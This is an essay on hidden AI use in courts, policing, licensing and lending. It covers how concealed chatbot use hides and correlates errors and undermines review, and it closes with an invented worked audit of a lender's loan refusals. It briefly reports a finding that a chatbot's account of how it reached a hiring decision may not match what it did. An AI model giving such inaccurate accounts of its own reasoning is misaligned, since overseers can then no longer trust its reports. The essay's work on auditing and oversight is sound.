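Suppose the licensing office's 12 officers handle 3,000 files a year and all use the same chatbot to summarise them. The chatbot treats a withdrawn complaint as proven in 2 per cent of files, which makes 60 errors a year, or five per officer. Each officer also makes about ten mistakes of their own, so the complaints register shows roughly 15 for each of them. The manager sees no outlier, concludes that all the officers are a bit careless, and arranges training for them.

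The training may reduce the officers' own mistakes, but the other 60 mistakes will recur next year. If the register had a column for chatbot use, the manager would see that all 60 were of the same kind and came from files the chatbot had summarised. Changing the chatbot's instructions might fix the problem in an afternoon.

The judges' references to filing and clerical mistakes in the two American court cases had the same effect. For three months, another court reading those dockets would have learned to be careful about which draft it filed, but not to check what clerks and interns got from chatbots.

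Developers improve their models without hearing from every licensing office, so some faults will disappear even if nobody reports them. But developers are unlikely to fix faults caused by an office's own instructions, badly scanned letters or outdated copy of the rules. Only the office can find those, and to do so it has to know which decisions involved the tool.

Hidden use also leaves regulators without error rates. Williams argues that nobody can decide how far to rely on a legal AI tool without knowing how often it fails, how badly, and how likely someone is to catch the failure. In official documents, New York repeatedly calls for these figures, which do not exist, and tells legal aid programmes to track their own error rates. A programme cannot calculate an error rate if its staff hide their AI use, because it does not know how many documents the tool helped to write.

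### One mistake that looks like three opinions

Suppose 1,000 suitable drivers each apply to three councils. In one version, officers at each council decide separately and wrongly refuse 10 per cent of suitable drivers. In the other, all three councils copy the decisions of the same tool, which also wrongly refuses 10 per cent.

| Councils that refuse the driver | Officers decide separately | All copy one tool |
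|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 900 |
| One | 243 | 0 |
| Two | 27 | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 100 |

Both columns contain 300 wrong refusals. But when officers decide separately, only one of the 1,000 drivers can't get a licence anywhere, compared with 100 when the councils share a tool.

A fourth council then receives an application from a driver the other three have refused. Besides the 1,000 suitable drivers, 250 unsuitable ones have applied to all three, and both the officers and the tool refuse 80 per cent of unsuitable drivers. If officers decided separately, all three would refuse 128 unsuitable drivers and one suitable driver, so the fourth council could be more than 99 per cent sure that the applicant was unsuitable. If the councils copied one tool, they would all refuse 200 unsuitable drivers and 100 suitable ones, so the fourth council could be only 67 per cent sure. If the records named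 the tool, the fourth council would know to count the three refusals as one. Otherwise, it would see a different officer's signature on each file, and the refusals would look independent.

Having a different person make the decisions with each copy of the tool may not restore much independence between those decisions. In the hiring experiment, two participants screening for the same well-paid job without advice would have favoured the same group about half the time, by chance. If both had received the advice extremely biased towards White candidates, they would have agreed about 83 per cent of the time, without having learned anything more about the candidates.

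The Dane County trial suggests a smaller problem, since a shared score that changes the balance of decisions by six in a hundred would leave most judges' errors as independent as before. Human errors aren't fully independent anyway, because officers attend the same courses and read the same manuals. How much a shared tool adds to the overlap between errors depends on how closely people follow it, which the signed decisions don't show.

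The same caution applies to facial recognition. Storer's *Who governs police AI?* reports that British police run more than 25,000 searches a month comparing images from CCTV, phones and doorbells with a national database of custody photographs. If two forces put the same face through the same software and both write in their reports that "officers identified" the suspect, a prosecutor may think two people recognised the same man.

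### Testing review on decisions that nobody reviewed

Regulators often accept AI in serious decisions on condition that a person checks its output. To find out whether that works, they need to know how often reviewers catch the tool's mistakes. Suppose a tool is wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases. Reviewers read half the files properly and catch 40 of the 50 mistakes in them. They sign the other half unread and catch none. If every file records a human review, the agency will report that reviewers catch 40 per cent of errors. The actual rate is 80 per cent when reviewers read the file and zero when they don't. The agency might then add a second reviewer to every case instead of making sure the first one reads the file.

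Secret use can also distort experiments, because they depend on a comparison group that works without the tool. Suppose a tool's advice raises the share of correct decisions from 70 to 80 per cent. If 40 per cent of the comparison group secretly consult the same tool, that group will score 74 per cent, and the measured benefit will shrink from ten points to six. A harmful tool would look less harmful for the same reason. This was hardly a problem when the tool was a risk score that only the court could supply, but any participant in an experiment today may have a chatbot on their phone.

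Rules already rely on human review as if it had been tested. Williams finds that New York's courts and bar associations prescribe training, checklists and careful review where they lack evidence about the tools. When the court system's technology division approves a tool for staff, it means that the tool is technically safe to use, not that it is good at any particular task.

In Britain, the Surveillance Camera Code of Practice requires "human intervention" before police act on a facial recognition match. Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, told Storer that a force can give any officer basic training in "decision-making" and have them sign off a match. Thames Valley Police arrested Alvi Choudhury at home in Southampton after software matched him to footage of a burglary in Milton Keynes, a city he says he has never visited. Neville says the force had about 40 officers with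 exceptional ability to recognise faces and consulted none of them. Neville trains such officers, so he has an interest in the comparison. Even so, if an untrained colleague's glance satisfies the code, a count of matches with "human intervention" is very weak evidence of how well people check them.

### Who takes the blame

When a hidden tool's error is discovered, someone has to answer for it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes how the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers. The term refers to the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside. One of Elish's examples is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and pilots with little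 practice at flying by hand at high altitude stalled the aircraft. The pilots received much of the blame, although reliance on automation had contributed to their lack of practice.

The known cases seem to fit at first. Judge Wingate pointed to a law clerk, Judge Neals to an intern, and a Brazilian judge to an overworked staff member. Neals also cited a second rule that the intern had broken. Bloomberg Government reports that he told the Senate the intern's law school strictly prohibits using AI in internships.

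But the clerk and the intern had far more control than Elish's pilots. They chose to use a chatbot, typed the questions, and could have looked up every case in the answer. It is fair to blame them for that. They did not control whether anyone else would check the draft before a judge's name went on it. The lack of that check was the more serious failure, because an intern's bad research should not be able to reach a published ruling without review. A judge could have anticipated this problem. Magistrate Judge Allison Goddard told Bloomberg Government that interns now arrive having learned to write with AI and may think it is fine to use it in chambers.

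The final consequences also fell on more senior people than the theory predicts. Law360's *'Grave Errors'* reports that the Fifth Circuit blamed the judge's own careless use of AI and removed the judge from the case. In the West Midlands affair, the chief constable left his job and the force switched off Copilot. The employee who ran the search is under investigation, along with four other people.

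Elish's idea fits better where a person must vouch for a tool but has little chance to question it. Referees in Nevada's planned benefits system would have faced an inquiry whenever they disagreed with the draft. Police in Coral Springs left face searches out of their reports because their department told them to, so if a court blamed an officer for the omission, the officer would be taking the blame for a policy. In New York, if a judge adopts the state's model rule, people without lawyers must certify that they have reviewed AI-assisted filings, on the same terms as attorneys. Williams objects that this gives the job of evaluating AI to those least able to do it.

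Concealment can also protect junior staff for a while. Above the Law's *Judges Admit The Obvious, Concede AI Used For Hallucinated Opinions* suggests that both judges used the "clerical" excuse in a good-faith effort to avoid blaming interns. That reading is generous, because the excuse also protected the judges. Still, disclosure can leave juniors with the blame, because they usually do the typing and a log that records only who used the tool will name only them. The log should also name the people responsible for reviewing and approving the draft.

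### The case for treating AI like a law clerk

Rulings don't list which paragraphs a clerk drafted, and the parties accept this because the judge is responsible for every word. Defenders of unrecorded AI help see no reason to change that rule. They argue that it gives the signer a motive to check every draft, whether a person or an AI wrote it, and that it can be applied without defining AI. A ruling's reasons are public, so an appeals court can test them without knowing who wrote them, and if they are sound, it is hard to identify anyone the missing label has harmed.

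Delay harms people. Judge Xavier Rodriguez timed himself writing a 130-page set of findings and, after releasing it, had an AI tool draft findings for the same case. He told Bloomberg Government that the parties could have had a checked decision in two months instead of ten. His estimate may be optimistic, because he already knew the right answers when he read the draft. But saving even four months would matter to someone waiting for a ruling.

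Compulsory labels could discourage judges from using such tools, given how much trust people lose when they admit to using AI. Avoiding a tool can lead to worse decisions. In the trial with 50 physicians, the doctors would have scored higher if they had submitted the model's answers unchanged.

The law professor Lawrence Lessig adds a charge of hypocrisy. In "Against AI-shaming", a December 2026 post excerpted in *A quote from Lawrence Lessig* (Willison, 2026), he observes that important people constantly have staff write for them and everyone ignores it. If society is going to shame ordinary people for using AI, he writes, "let's shame the relatively powerful for using staff". The passage is about ordinary people's writing and doesn't mention court rulings, but the charge clearly applies to a judge who uses three clerks and no chatbot.

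### How a chatbot differs from a clerk

Pasquale makes the common objection that a clerk reasons and a language model doesn't. Schlegel, in *The tool followed my instructions*, puts it from a judge's point of view: "The tool followed my instructions. My clerk understood the assignment." But a good model, like a good clerk, may notice that the judge has asked the wrong question, and a poor clerk may not.

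Other differences would remain however good the models became. A clerk works for one judge, so a clerk's blind spot affects one judge's cases, whereas a popular model's can affect thousands of courts at once. A clerk who used to work for one of the parties would normally have to stay out of the case, but nobody would think to ask whether the chatbot that drafted a ruling had also drafted the winning side's brief. A judge can also ask a clerk, "Did you read the second letter?" and hold the clerk to the answer, but a chatbot's account of how it reached a result may not match what it did, as Roy and colleagues found with hiring decisions.

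The comparison with a clerk also assumes that the judge knows who wrote the draft. Neals did not know that an intern had used ChatGPT. A judge who expects a human draft will check whether the reasoning is sound but may not think to check whether the cases exist. So even if the signer's responsibility is all that matters, staff have to tell the signer when they have used AI. Nobody can hold the signer responsible for an error until someone discovers it, and each of the effects described above makes discovery less likely.

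The hiring experiment gives the critics only limited support. It casts doubt on a signer's claim that a draft made no difference. New York's guidance lets judges delegate drafting to AI but not judgment, and a judge could sincerely believe they had followed that rule while letting the draft influence their decision. But a clerk's draft probably sways judges in much the same way, so the experiment is a reason to examine the influence of all drafts.

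The defenders are right that the signer must answer for the decision, that nobody needs a public notice about corrected grammar, and that a bare "AI was used" label reduces trust and tells the reader little. But a signature cannot replace a record, as the critics say. An internal log of the kind described earlier could hold most of what oversight needs. It would be enough to trace a fault, spot a shared error or test whether review works, and it wouldn't shame anyone publicly. The person affected needs to hear about the tool when it supplied facts or reasons for the decision, because only then would knowing about it change how they appeal. A court could meet Lessig's complaint about double standards by also recording the clerk's part in the draft.

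## A worked audit of a lender's loan refusals

The lender in this case kept no such log. The lender and all its figures are invented. It refused 5,000 applications for personal loans in 2025 and told its regulator that its 25 loan officers had decided all of them without AI. A former employee disputes this, and the regulator hires an auditor to find out who is right. Published audit guides would help the auditor with only part of the job.

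### What the public-sector guides cover

*Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a guide from the US Government Accountability Office, gives auditors a simple routine for each topic: collect the documents, review them, and interview the people involved. It distinguishes three kinds of evidence (testimony, documents and direct observation) and notes that documents can support or challenge what people say. The evidence must be sufficient, relevant, valid and reliable. The same routine and standards apply to an audit of a private lender.

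But GAO's governance procedures start from an AI system that the organisation has already identified. In the first procedure, auditors collect the plans that set out each system's goals. A lender that says it has no AI systems would have no plans to hand over.

The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026), written for committees that oversee British public bodies, comes closer. It warns that AI now works in the background of mainstream software and that users don't always notice it. It suggests asking whether accountability is clear when AI is embedded in a supplier's product. None of its questions on strategy, skills, data, security or pilots covers how to find an undeclared tool. The office has also produced an audit catalogue with five other countries' audit offices. The catalogue's summary lists six areas, from governance to monitoring live systems,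 none of which is a search for undeclared tools.

A case from Australia is more useful as a model. *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner, 2024) describes how a government lawyer noticed odd language in a child protection worker's report to a children's court. The worker's report listed a doll among the "age-appropriate toys" that showed good parenting, although it also stated that the father had used the doll for sexual purposes. The department interviewed the worker, who admitted using ChatGPT, and then reviewed all 796 cases the worker's unit had handled in a year.

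### From the question to the sample

The auditor and the regulator first define AI as a language model or a machine-learning score, excluding the credit agency's score that the lender already declares. Without this definition, "Did the lender use AI?" would be too vague to audit, because almost every lender uses some kind of credit score. The auditor and the regulator also limit the audit to calendar year 2025. Before testing, they write down which result on each test would count as suspicious, so that the auditor can't run ten tests and report only the one that looked bad.

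The auditor has the lender stop all automatic deletion before interviewing anyone, because interviews would warn staff who have something to delete. The lender keeps web logs for 90 days and the audit begins on 1 February 2026, so logs from before November are already gone. The remaining logs can show only that staff visited chatbots, as in Victoria, where the department's logs showed that nearly 900 employees had opened the ChatGPT website in six months.

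Next, the auditor lists the lender's software. The invoices include no AI product, but the supplier's release notes show that an update on 1 July added an AI panel to the lender's case-management program. In this panel, a language model summarises each application and recommends "approve" or "refuse". The panel came free with the existing licence, so the auditor would not have found it by checking purchases alone.

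The auditor can now ask officers about the panel without calling it AI. Each officer goes through a recent refusal, screen by screen. All 25 say they make their own decisions. Three mention "the grey box", but none of the three thinks of it as AI. The auditor also asks what colleagues do, because in Victoria the worker denied entering personal information into ChatGPT, but colleagues indicated that the worker had typed in clients' names while showing them how to use it.

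The auditor then draws 300 refusals at random. If AI had helped shape 50 of the 5,000, the sample would miss all 50 about 5 per cent of the time, assuming the reviewers recognise every case they see. If they recognise half, the chance of finding none rises to about 22 per cent. Victoria's reviewers often couldn't tell whether ChatGPT or poor practice was to blame for a bad document, and sometimes disagreed with each other. The auditor therefore has two people read each file separately, without knowing who decided it or when.

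### Timing, text and replay

The median time between opening a file and refusing it fell from 14 minutes in the first half of the year to 6 minutes in the second. An AI-text detector flagged two of the 150 sampled refusals from the first half and three of the 150 from the second, but this result is no help because officers build their reasons from stock phrases.

The replay test needs approvals as well as refusals, since a tool that refused everybody would match every refusal. The auditor takes 200 decisions from each half of the year and runs them through the panel. The panel's results match 156 of the earlier decisions (78 per cent) and 180 of the later ones (90 per cent).

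This requires the supplier's cooperation. GAO advises agencies to write access to data, models and parameters into their contracts, but this lender did not, so the regulator has to press the supplier for the version that officers had. The auditor must also keep the panel's format, because asking for a score out of 100 would test a different tool. Roy and colleagues found that models generally distinguished better-qualified job candidates more reliably when giving a score than when giving a pass or fail.

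### Combining the signals

The auditor wants to know how likely it is that officers routinely followed the panel after 1 July. After the interviews, but before seeing any test results, the auditor put this at 20 per cent, which is odds of 0.25 (20 divided by 80).

For each result, the auditor then estimates how often it would occur at lenders with hidden AI use and at lenders without it.

| Result | Per 100 lenders with hidden use | Per 100 lenders without it | Ratio |
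|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals speed up this much | 60 | 20 | 3 |
| Agreement with the tool rises this much | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| Both, if the two are independent | 30 | 2 | 15 |
| Both, if they overlap | 35 | 5 | 7 |

If the two results are independent, the auditor multiplies the starting odds of 0.25 by three and then by five, which gives odds of 3.75, or a probability of 79 per cent. If they overlap as in the last row, the auditor multiplies the starting odds by seven instead, which gives odds of 1.75, or a probability of 64 per cent.

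Overlap matters because one ordinary cause can produce both results. Suppose a price-comparison website began sending the lender many applicants with no income that summer. Officers would refuse them quickly, and the panel would recommend refusing them too. The faster times already make easier files a likely explanation, and easier files would also lead to higher agreement, so multiplying by the full five would count the same evidence twice.

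The Victorian investigation involved evidence of this kind. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner gave five grounds for finding that the worker had entered names into ChatGPT. Three relied on the text of the same court report: signs of ChatGPT throughout, names in the passages that showed those signs, and strange content that the worker had not corrected. Colleagues' observations came from a separate source, so they probably added more support than another oddity in the report would have.

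The auditor can reduce the overlap by asking experienced officers to grade the files by difficulty and comparing only files of similar difficulty. If agreement with the panel also rose on the hard files, the website can't explain the rise.

All these ratios are judgments, since nobody has counted a hundred such lenders. The starting figure matters even more. With the overlapping evidence, a starting figure of 5 per cent rises to 27 per cent, and one of 50 per cent rises to 88 per cent. The auditor should publish that range, because "64 per cent" alone looks like a measurement.

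### The supplier's log

As soon as the panel was discovered, the auditor asked the supplier for usage logs, which record each time an officer opened the panel. The logs arrived last because the supplier first had to separate them from other customers' data. If they had arrived at once, much of the testing would have been unnecessary.

Suppose the log shows that officers opened it before signing 1,900 of the 2,500 refusals in the second half of the year. If such a log is 20 times as likely with hidden use as without it, the odds of hidden use rise from 1.75 to 35, a probability of 97 per cent. Suppose instead the log shows that nobody opened it all year. If that is 50 times as likely without hidden use as with it, the probability falls to about 3 per cent. It doesn't reach zero because the log may be faulty.

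### Which findings the evidence permits

| Evidence | Finding it permits |
|---|---|
| One signal, such as faster refusals | A reason to look further |
| Several signals that ordinary causes don't explain, preferably with an office-wide log | A statement about the whole office |
| A log, draft or admission tied to particular files and one person, checked against that person's reply | A finding about a named officer |

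Timing alone would raise the auditor's estimated probability of hidden AI use to 43 per cent, which justifies only a request for more records. Timing and replay together make hidden use more likely than not, but only for someone who accepts the 20 per cent starting figure. Before receiving the log, the auditor should report that decisions changed in July and that the cause is unknown. With the log of 1,900 openings, the auditor can say that officers as a group relied on AI recommendations and that the lender's statement was wrong.

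None of this shows which officers were responsible. If 12 of the 25 officers caused the whole change, an officer picked at random would more likely than not have had nothing to do with it. If all 25 were innocent and each were tested separately, with a 5 per cent chance of being wrongly flagged, there would be a 72 per cent chance of flagging at least one.

The Victorian report separates these levels. It made its finding about the unnamed worker on the balance of probabilities, meaning that the finding was more likely true than not. For the rest of the unit, it reports only that 100 of the 796 cases had indicators that ChatGPT may have been used, and that no other team member admitted using it. These indicators do not establish that ChatGPT was used in all 100 cases.

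The balance of probabilities may be too low a standard when someone could lose their job. The Victorian investigation was deciding whether to issue a compliance notice to the department, not whether to punish the worker. An auditor who named 25 officers while only 64 per cent sure of each should expect to be wrong about nine of them.

### The officer's right to reply

*Chapter 9* of GAO's US government auditing standards, which covers reporting on performance audits, sets requirements for obtaining the views of responsible officials. Those officials normally speak for the organisation, which may want to blame an individual officer, so the auditor should hear from that officer separately.

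Suppose the log records that officer 14 opened the panel before 94 of 100 refusals. The auditor sends the officer the draft finding, the log entries and the files, and allows three weeks for a reply. The officer answers that the panel opens by itself when the large-text setting is on. The auditor tries the setting and confirms this, so the 94 entries don't show that the officer chose to open the panel. Before relying on the total of 1,900, the auditor must also check how many other officers used that setting.

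But in nine of the files, the officer's reasons repeat a mistake that appears in the panel and nowhere in the application. One applicant had been in the same job for 11 years, but both the panel and the refusal listed two months. The officer can't explain this. The auditor can now find that officer 14 took reasons from the panel in nine refusals. The finding doesn't extend to the other 91, and it doesn't mean that the nine applicants would otherwise have got their loans. But the lender must check whether the notices it sent those nine applicants gave accurate reasons.

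A reply may not end the disagreement. The Victorian department saw the draft report and accepted that it had breached privacy rules, but still argued that the investigation had not found any staff using generative AI to produce content for sensitive work. The Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner published the department's response and wrote that it had found the opposite, so readers could compare the two accounts.

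### If the audit clears the lender

If nobody opened the panel, and the rise in agreement disappears once the auditor compares files of similar difficulty, the lender's account is probably true. The auditor should report this as prominently as it would have reported an accusation, and should not publish the names of officers whose results looked odd during the audit.

The auditors should report that they found no evidence that AI helped shape these refusals. They can't conclude that no officer used AI, because the early web logs are gone, someone may have used a private phone, and the sample could have missed a few dozen cases. The former employee may have seen the panel on the screen and honestly assumed that colleagues used it. The lender should tell the regulator that its software includes an AI recommendation, and either switch the panel off or start recording when officers open it.
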